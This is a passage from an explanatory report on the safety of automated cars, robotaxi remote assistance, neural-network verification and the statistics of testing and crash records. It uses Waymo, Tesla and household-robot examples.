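Some automated cars let the driver stop watching but may ask them to take over. Suppose the driver needs eight seconds to put down a book, look around and take control. At 30 m/s, the car travels 240 metres in that time. If the driver then has to stop, braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres, for a total of 315 metres.

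The car can reduce this distance by slowing down while it waits. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s², it will have covered 176 metres after eight seconds and be travelling at 14 m/s. Stopping from there takes another 16 metres, for a total of 192 metres. The gentle braking saves 123 metres, though it could surprise a driver close behind.

A takeover request suits events that the car can predict, such as a motorway exit on its map, but not sudden failures. When the taxi in the earlier example lost its laser scanner, it had to start braking within 0.35 seconds, long before a person could have understood the situation. A car that relies on takeover therefore needs another fallback that can keep it safe while the driver gets ready, or if the driver never takes over.

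In October 2026, the UN was discussing how a car should judge whether a person is ready to take over. UN Regulation No. 185, on automated vehicles, requires that person to be "suitably engaged". Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road-safety group ETSC proposed a fuller test, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The person would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. They could look between several areas relevant to driving instead of having to keep their eyes on one. Touching the steering wheel would no longer be the test, which makes sense because someone can hold the wheel while reading.

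The same group proposed that the car should stop any film or game it provides when the handover begins, alert the driver through more than one sense, and reduce its own control gradually. If the person started driving unsafely, the car could take back full control. These changes would address the first moments after a takeover, when a driver may be steering without yet fully understanding the traffic. Their effect depends on how well the car can recognise unsafe driving, and the manufacturer would still have to show that it can.

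### Remote assistance and remote driving

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so companies employ people elsewhere to help. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice and the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link. A one-second delay may be harmless when a parked car is waiting for advice but disastrous when a remote driver needs to brake.

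Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Aurora was one of seven companies that answered questions from US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. The table combines their answers with later figures from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

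| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay on the data link |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph | Median 150 milliseconds within the US, 250 from abroad |
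| Zoox | No | At worst 333 milliseconds |

These delays include only the time taken to transmit data. A person also has to read the request, study the images and choose an answer. Waymo says in its letter that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but gives no number or worst case. It also says the car usually resolves the question itself before the agent replies.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the fullest staffing figures. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. They answer requests from the whole fleet and don't watch particular cars. This can work when requests are rare and scattered, but the power cut the previous December showed that it can fail when many cars need help at once.

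All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate staff workload or how often staff give wrong advice. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. The reasons for requests have therefore changed, but the number of requests may not have fallen.

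Remote driving has a worse record in the few cases made public. Tesla permits it as a last resort to move a car out of a bad position. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a crash in Austin in July 2025 in which a remote operator sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. A second remote-driving crash happened there in January 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), a third happened in May, when an operator helping a car out of a dead-end street drove it into a tree stump. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many remote drives ended safely, so the crash rate can't be calculated.

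Tesla's speed cap limits the harm from such mistakes. At 10 mph, a car with a delay of 300 milliseconds in each direction travels 2.7 metres before it can respond to something the operator sees, even if the operator reacts instantly. At 30 m/s, it would travel 18 metres.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

Remote assistance can also introduce an error. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

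Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles will reject unsafe advice. The doubt is justified. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is most likely to request help when its interpretation is uncertain, which is also when it has the least basis for rejecting the answer.

The office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed, but neither looks like a good explanation. A delay of a fraction of a second mattered little because the car was stationary, and the agent was in Michigan, whereas Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines. The investigators haven't yet determined the cause. Whatever it is, the car could have treated the answer more cautiously. The software could require a second agent to confirm any "no", because wrongly passing a bus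 can kill a child and waiting unnecessarily takes only a minute.

### Whether people can catch rare errors

Human supervision can help because people can notice dangers that the machine has misread. In Tempe, the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. Takeover requests and remote assistance can't replace this supervision, because both usually start when the machine detects a problem, and it sends no request when it fails without detecting one.

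The objection to human supervision is that silent failures are the hardest for people to catch. They come without warning after long periods of normal operation, and may leave two seconds to respond. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Better discipline and driver monitoring help, but they can't give a person more time to respond.

The objection applies most strongly to continuous watching and much less to the other roles. An agent advising a parked taxi, or an owner deciding whether to heat an oven, has time to look and a specific question to answer. They still make mistakes, but their employer or the manufacturer can measure and reduce those errors. For fast-moving machines, a supervisor is easier to justify as an addition to automatic protections than as a replacement for them. Uber weakened its car's emergency braking and relied on the operator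 to compensate, but the braking would have been most useful when she looked away.

Developers can also test supervisors the way they test a checker. A company whose staff review a household robot's plans could occasionally mix in a recorded plan known to be dangerous and not connected to any robot. If staff approve 20 of 100 such plans, the company should expect them to stop about 80 percent of dangerous plans, and fewer if they have learned to recognise the tests.

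## What mathematical proof can show about a learned component

A trained neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so software called a verifier can sometimes prove a statement about every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Testing can show roughly how often a network fails, but not whether it will fail on the next input. Planting 100 dangerous plans to see how often supervisors miss one has the same limitation.

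An engineer gives the verifier the network, a set of possible inputs and a set of safe outputs. The verifier checks whether every input in the set produces a safe output. For the connected oven, the inputs might be all thermometer readings from 0 to 300°C combined with all cooking times up to three hours, and the safe outputs might be recommendations of 250°C or less (illustrative figures). The verifier may prove that every output is safe, find a counterexample (an input that produces an unsafe output), or run out of time.

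### Bounding a two-neuron network

Many networks are built from a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two of them:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5), with *x* between 0 and 1

The simplest way to bound *y* is to carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network, a method called bound propagation. The first term lies between 0 and 1. In the second term, *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. This gives *y* a lower bound of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1.

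These bounds are correct but wider than the true range, which is 0 to 0.5. For *y* to equal −0.5, *x* would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. If the safe outputs were −0.1 to 0.6, the network would be safe, but these bounds couldn't prove it.

The verifier can improve the bounds by splitting the inputs at *x* = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. Below 0.5, the second term is zero, so *y* = *x* and lies between 0 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the second term is *x* − 0.5. Simple interval arithmetic would still give 0 to 1 because it treats the two appearances of *x* as unrelated. Keeping the linear terms instead gives *x* − (*x* − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. Together, the two cases give the true range, 0 to 0.5.

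Linear bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is never less than *x* − 0.5, so *y* can't exceed 0.5. Over this range it is also never more than *x*/2, so *y* is at least *x*/2 and can't be negative. The leading verifiers tighten bounds like these as far as possible, and split only when the result is still too loose.

Splitting takes a lot of computation because each undecided neuron, a ReLU that could be on or off, doubles the number of cases. With 300 undecided neurons, there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases. Usually far fewer are undecided. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) found only 7 undecided neurons in a first pass over a controller with 500, which leaves at most 128 cases.

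### Why verification can be slow

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if software can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one is hard. Here the solution is a counterexample, which software can check by running the network once. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in the original proof and shows that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

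A set of test networks described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from. The designer of the set turned logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means finding true and false values that satisfy them all. The network receives these values as inputs, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Half of the network calculates whether every condition holds, and the other half flags any input between 0 and 1. The designer defined an output as unsafe if every condition holds and no input is flagged. A counterexample therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

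NP-completeness describes the worst case. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 of these networks, which had up to 100 inputs. But an engineer has no guarantee that a verifier will finish on a particular network, and a slightly larger network can take vastly longer.

### From aircraft advice to the 2026 competition

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible instructions. In 2017, researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property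 held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94 percent. The table shows its results on seven groups of problems.

| Networks | Property to prove | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
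| ACAS Xu, about 13,000 parameters | Ten rules for the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Label survives small changes to between one and all of a photo's pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Label survives a tiny camera movement, such as 0.01 mm | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Simplified object detector | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
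| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to resist pixel changes | Label survives such changes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem for the largest network but left 77 of 200 unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The type of network and the range of inputs both affect difficulty. These rates don't predict success on an arbitrary network, because the designers of several groups of problems removed the easy ones beforehand.

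The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to a driverless taxi. Two of the three classifiers recognised more than 95 percent of German test signs, yet no tool proved that any of the chosen images would keep its label under small pixel changes. Training a network to resist such changes makes these proofs possible but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Among the specially trained classifiers, one designed for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range labelled 83.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 57.2 percent for a version of the same network designed for changes of up to 8/255.

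A verifier can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. False proofs are harder to expose than false counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and the organisers accepted them because no other tool had produced a counterexample. That is weaker evidence than checking each proof independently. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that other software can check.

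### From one output to the closed loop

Each action a machine takes changes the network's next input, so a proof about a single output doesn't show that the machine is safe. Verifiers therefore calculate reachable sets. They begin with every state the machine could start in, bound the actions the network could choose there, and use equations of motion to find every state the machine could be in one step later. If they repeat this for a number of steps and none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the machine is safe for those steps.

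The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at every step. The taxi from the first section, for example, halves its distance from the lane centre in each cycle. If it starts up to 40 centimetres off on either side, a verifier that bounds position and steering separately starts with a position between −40 and 40 and a correction between −20 and 20. Separate bounds leave out the fact that the correction always opposes the error, so adding them gives −60 to 60. After two more steps, the bounds are −135 to 135, although the taxi is by then at most 5 centimetres from the centre.

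The shape a verifier uses to store the set of possible states can also add error. Suppose the states fill a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier encloses the result in an upright box each time. The box's sides grow by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps, the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

Verifiers can reduce this growth by dividing the starting states into small cells, keeping the linear terms over several steps, or working backwards from the unsafe states, but all three methods take more computing time.

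*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the difficulty of checking whether a ReLU network can reach an unsafe state depends on how the number of steps is limited. If every step is written out individually as part of the problem, the check is NP-complete, as it is for a single output. If the limit is written as a number, such as 1,000,000, which takes only seven digits, the check is NEXP-complete, a much harder class for which no fast general method can exist. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. This holds even for networks only four neurons wide, because such a network can simulate any computer program if it runs repeatedly.

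Proofs that cover unlimited running time are still possible for particular machines. Engineers can look for a set of states that the machine never leaves, which is how the barrier functions described earlier work. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables. The winner proved six and found counterexamples to the other six.

### The largest controllers with proofs

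Akinwande and colleagues tested their verifier CLIPPER and five others on learned controllers from a 2025 competition. The table shows some of the results for properties that appear to be true.

| Machine | State variables | Neurons | Time covered | Fastest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s | 2.4 s |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 13.3 s |
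| Four-rotor drone | 12 | 192 | 5 s | None |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 512 | 40 s | None |

The largest controller with a proof had 500 neurons, and an older verifier took four and a half hours on the same problem. The machine's motion can be harder to bound than the network. In these tests, CLIPPER never split a neuron, because splitting the machine's states was always expected to give a larger improvement.

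All five controllers receive a few exact numbers, such as speed and distance. The driving systems that Guan and colleagues survey may take in several camera views, laser scans, maps and written instructions, and some output a distribution of paths. The vision-language-action models in household robots often have billions of parameters. Nobody has closed-loop proofs for recommenders like these on real roads or in real homes.

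Researchers have made some progress with a single camera. In one simulated test, a network uses camera images to brake for a stationary obstacle. The verifier can't calculate what a real camera would record, so a second network generates an image for each distance. In 2025, the best verifier left 38.7 percent of the combinations of distance and speed undecided. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a different image generator. Its verifier either proved safe or marked unsafe every combination for greyscale images, and more than 80 percent for a colour version.

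### What more computing power would not solve

An engineer can write "250°C or less" as an inequality, but nobody has a formula over a million pixel values that is true exactly when an image shows a pedestrian. If one existed, a car could use it to detect pedestrians instead of a neural network.

The image properties in the competition avoid this problem by starting with a picture whose label is already known. The verifier then tries to prove that the network will still give that label if the picture changes slightly. Such a proof covers slightly altered copies of one picture of a pedestrian, but not pictures of a different person, a wheelchair user or somebody half hidden by a van. A network that labelled every image "pedestrian" would pass all such tests on pictures of pedestrians.

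Generating the pictures allows larger changes, but the proof then covers only pictures the generator can produce. The generator in the original braking test had four inputs for variation, each limited to between −0.01 and 0.01. These inputs had no direct physical meaning, so an engineer couldn't tell which weather the proof covered. Akinwande and colleagues replaced them with physical conditions, such as lighting, so that an engineer can see what the proof includes. But they trained their generator on simulated images, so it could still omit the glare that hides a cyclist from the taxi's real camera.

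The equations of motion may also be wrong. For the controllers in the table, the verifiers checked positions only at fixed intervals of 0.1 to 1 second. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results, and rounding could push an output near a limit onto the unsafe side. Accounting for a chip's limited precision can make verification even harder. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that this raises the problem from NP-complete to PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder.

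Even a correct proof about an accurate model may cover the wrong property. The car-following controller in the table starts 79 to 100 metres behind a car that then brakes. The proof shows that for five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the follower's speed. It doesn't cover a third car cutting in. A controller that braked to a halt for no reason would also satisfy the property, although another vehicle could then hit the follower from behind.

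In 2026, the competition added 50 tests of whether the aircraft networks' outputs were monotonic, meaning that they always moved in the same direction as an input increased. The tools found counterexamples in all 50. An output that isn't monotonic may be harmless, but proofs of the original properties would not have revealed this behaviour.

### Proving the checker instead

Because of these limits, many engineers argue that it is better to prove properties of the checker and trusted controller. Both can be small, with requirements that engineers can write as formulas. Proofs about them also remain valid when the developer retrains the recommender, whereas a proof about a network applies only to one set of parameters.

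*A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* follows this approach, proving that the trusted controller is safe but not the learned one. In the electricity-network simulations described earlier, the design kept the system safe even when an attacker interfered with the learned controller. The design doesn't require an exact model of the electricity network, but it does require a limit on the model's error.

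The braking test suggests how much engineers can prove without examining the network. Before their later paper settled the greyscale version, Akinwande and colleagues used CLIPPER on the 3,868 combinations of distance and speed that the 2025 verifier had left undecided. They first ignored the network and assumed that it would never brake. If drag alone would stop the car in time, the car is safe whatever the network does. This calculation takes microseconds, and it settled 1,105 combinations, compared with 1,116 for all the methods together.

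That result supports using simple proofs, but 2,752 combinations remained undecided. Showing that the unaided controller was safe for those combinations required a better analysis of the network. A checker that applies the brakes early enough is another solution, because the proof then depends on the brakes instead of the network's choices.

A proof about a checker still depends on assumptions about the world, such as how hard the taxi can brake on a wet road. But an engineer can measure the braking, which is much easier than defining every possible image of a pedestrian.

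Verifying a network is still useful if the trusted controller is a small learned network with measurable inputs. The black-box Simplex design can avoid the need for this verification by checking each plan while the machine is running.

None of these methods proves that the taxi will detect a cyclist. The developer needs evidence from testing to show how often it misses one.

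## What testing and operating records can show

If the household robot carries a full cup across a kitchen 300 times without a spill, a high failure rate is unlikely, but the robot may still spill occasionally. A robot that spills on average once in 1,000 trips has about a three in four chance of completing 300 trips without a spill.

If the robot fails with probability *p* on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of *n* clean trips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, engineers usually set this chance to 5 percent:

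(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A record of 300 trips without a failure supports a failure rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, because a robot with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of such a record. By the same rule, the 240 collision-free trials that Huang and colleagues ran with a robot arm support a collision rate below one in 80.

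### How many miles a death rate needs

For a rate of 1 death per 100 million miles, the rule requires about 300 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock published an influential version of this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

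That requirement assumes the fleet kills nobody. To estimate a death rate to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by then, a distance its successor, Waymo, now covers in a few days. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's driverless total as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The 2016 conclusion still applies to a developer that wants to prove a low death rate before carrying its first passenger.

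### How Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers

Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo counts about 183 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it counts about 3 instead of about 58.

The crash rates for human drivers start from police crash records and traffic counts for the counties where the taxis run. Waymo leaves out freeways and keeps only passenger vehicles. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

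The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. These make up 32 percent of injury crashes by a national estimate, so Waymo raises the human crash rate by nearly half. Without this step, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities.

Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, so they provide a useful check. These crashes were also 82 percent less frequent.

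The benefit varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent less frequent. A taxi can avoid entering an intersection at the wrong moment, but it can do less about a driver who runs into it from behind.

### What independent researchers found

In January 2026, Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the robotaxi industry's safety (*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, 2026). The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* took the opposite view, noting that outsiders could access Waymo's data but few had analysed them.

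The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published such an analysis in July, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It uses the crash reports that operators must file with the US government, but excludes 78 percent of the crashes as too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. Waymo's taxis had 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024.

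Teoh and colleagues reached a result close to Waymo's 82 percent by a very different method. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while theirs is 1.27. They averaged over the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, but they also counted fewer of Waymo's own crashes. Both methods favour Waymo, though the size of its advantage in any one city depends heavily on such choices. Some of the local figures also rest on too few crashes to mean much. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

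Driverless cars have lower injury rates partly because many of them are empty. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all US operators. Among crashes above a set severity, someone was injured in 66 percent of those involving human drivers and 28 percent of those involving driverless cars. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. They can't explain the airbag result, since airbags also inflate in an empty car.

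Jang also found that driverless cars seldom cause rear-end crashes. In the more severe ones, they hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Being safer than the average driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. No public mileage figures exist for sober, attentive drivers. The nearest substitute is a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent less frequent than those for all human drivers, and 90 percent less frequent than those for people driving recent car models.

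### Why the miles say more about injuries than deaths

In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes in its 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. The injury figures are much stronger evidence, because Waymo had 14 injury crashes and would have had about 74 at the human rate.

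Waymo's taxis had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time they reached 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Two crashes are too few to support the claim Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, made to Zipper that this was a higher death rate than the US average of one per 80 million miles. They are compatible with anything from one fatal crash in 18 million miles to one in 520 million. The claim also compares fatal crashes per taxi mile with deaths per mile for all vehicles. At the IIHS rate for vehicles involved in fatal crashes, human drivers would have been involved in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles.

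A comparison with New York's for-hire drivers also rested on very few crashes. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported that researchers in New York compared 3 crashes with 16 and concluded that Waymo's rate of deadly or serious crashes was 1.5 times that of the for-hire drivers. They later withdrew the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. According to City Journal, one problem was the use of a broad definition of serious injury for all drivers and a different source for for-hire drivers.

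Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match the human record, assuming 50,000 rides a week. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, 300 million miles takes about 18 months. But the zero-failure rule no longer applies once a fatal crash has occurred. After two fatal crashes, the distance needed to support a rate below 1 per 100 million miles rises to about 630 million miles. Koopman has more recently suggested 2 billion miles for a clear comparison, and Waymo agrees that it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a result on deaths alone.

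### Rare conditions and new software

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1 percent of Waymo's miles were in thick fog, and that its taxis had injury crashes there at ten times the human rate. About 10 of the 183 injury crashes would then have happened in fog. Without them, the overall reduction would be 83 percent instead of 82, so nobody could detect the problem from the total.

Waymo's record includes no appreciable snow, and its comparison excludes freeways. Liu objects that the taxis mostly use roads with limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways only partly answers this objection, because people also drive on other fast roads. In the IIHS data, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

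A software update raises a similar difficulty, because the earlier miles were driven by a system that behaved differently. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that splitting them would leave too few for reliable statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total.

If Waymo discarded its earlier miles after each software update, it could still collect enough new ones to assess injuries quickly. Its taxis drove about 17 million miles a month in early 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have 63 injury crashes and Waymo's taxis, at their average rate, would have 11, so an update that made the taxis as dangerous as human drivers would be obvious within a month. A month is too short to assess deaths, because even human drivers would have only 0.4 fatal crashes over the same distance.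 Discarding all the earlier miles would also throw away relevant evidence, since an update to lane changing doesn't alter the brakes or sensors. But a developer that keeps those miles has to show which behaviour the update did not change.

### Making rare events common

Most miles are uneventful, so developers stage dangerous situations. For illustration, suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and the taxi handles 3,000 staged cut-ins without a collision. The zero-failure rule puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000 cut-ins, or fewer than one such collision per 10 million miles. Supporting the same claim with ordinary driving would take 30 million miles without a cut-in collision.

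This method works only if the staged cut-ins are as varied and difficult as real ones, and if the estimate of how often real ones happen is right. It also covers only cut-ins. Uber's software in Tempe could not predict a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and tests in which every pedestrian used a crosswalk would not have exposed that fault.

Developers also cannot test every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with three settings each, such as a road that is dry, wet or icy, make 59,049 combinations. A set of 27 carefully chosen tests can cover every pair of settings, but may still miss a hazard that arises only when three settings occur together, such as low sun, a wet road and a cyclist.

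Developers run such scenarios on a test track or in simulation. Track tests use real tyres, brakes and sensors, but each run takes time and dummies have to stand in for people. A simulator can run millions of cases, including ones too dangerous to stage. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a UN proposal for a global regulation that would require virtual, track and road tests, plus monitoring after release.

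The simplest tests using recorded drives compare the recommender's path with a human driver's. Guan and colleagues consider this weak evidence of safety. A path half a metre to the left of the human's gets the same score as one half a metre to the right, even if a cyclist is on the right. The recording also continues along the human's path, so the recommender never has to recover from its own mistakes. In closed-loop simulation, the recommender's actions move the car and change what it encounters next.

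### What a simulator's error does to the result

Suppose a simulator runs 10,000 encounters in which a pedestrian steps out ahead of a taxi travelling at 10 m/s (figures are illustrative). The taxi never hits anyone, but in 400 runs it stops with less than a metre to spare. The simulator assumes the taxi brakes at 4.35 m/s² and so stops in 11.5 metres. The real taxi brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 12.5 metres. It would therefore have hit the pedestrian in those 400 runs, 4 percent of the total, while the zero-failure rule applied to the simulation would suggest a collision rate below 0.03 percent.

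If the engineers know that the error is at most a metre, they can take the 400 doubtful runs to a track and still rely on the other 9,600. They can't assume the same limit at other speeds, because at 20 m/s the same mistake about the brakes adds 4 metres.

They could check how often the simulator is wrong by repeating a random sample of its encounters on the track. Suppose they repeat 300 and find none that the simulator passes but the real car fails. By the zero-failure rule, the simulator could still be wrongly passing up to 1 percent of encounters. A million clean simulated runs would then support only the claim that the real car fails in at most about 1 percent of encounters, which is hardly better than the 300 track runs alone would support. To lower that figure, they would need more comparisons with the real car rather than more simulations.

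Simulation can still suggest what would happen in crashes too rare for reliable statistics. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces what the sensors would detect and how the other driver would react.

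### From one kitchen to another

Robot developers rarely have mileage close to Waymo's, so they rely on trials. If all 300 of the robot's trips without a failure took place in one kitchen, they support a claim only about that kitchen. The next home may have a glass table, a darker floor or a dog, and the robot may fail there on most trips.

For a claim about homes in general, the number of homes matters more than the number of trips. Suppose the developer makes 3 trips in each of 100 randomly chosen homes, and all 300 trips finish without a failure. The rule supports the claim that fewer than 3 percent of homes would cause a failure in a set of three trips. That claim is weaker than "below 1 percent" but much more relevant to a customer.

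Scores on household benchmarks have the same limitation. Gemma 4 31B, for example, did worse outside its main simulated house. Real homes add further differences, such as worn joints, a camera at a slightly different angle, and people who move things while the robot is working. Developers who adjust a model until it scores well in their test rooms may also be fitting it to those rooms, so they need to keep some homes out of development entirely.

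### Where failure data are missing

| Machine | Public failure data | Public data on use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Crash reports that US operators must file | Waymo's miles, by area | Most other operators' miles, and miles by weather or with passengers aboard |
| Household robot | Results of research trials | Number of trials, usually in a few rooms | Injuries, near misses and hours of use in homes |
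| Connected oven | Recalls and general injury records | Very little | Fires and injuries linked to a recommendation, and hours of use |

Even the taxi data are incomplete. US operators must report crashes but not mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo. They want operators to report miles by month, place and type of supervision. The crash reports are also inconsistent. Waymo recorded its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one. Jang found that selecting only the reports with no operator gave 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. The number of towed cars is a misleading measure of damage, because fleets often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

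Household robots seem to have no comparable public record. For appliances, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission collects injury reports from a sample of hospitals. These reports include the type of product, but not its hours of use or whether software chose the temperature.

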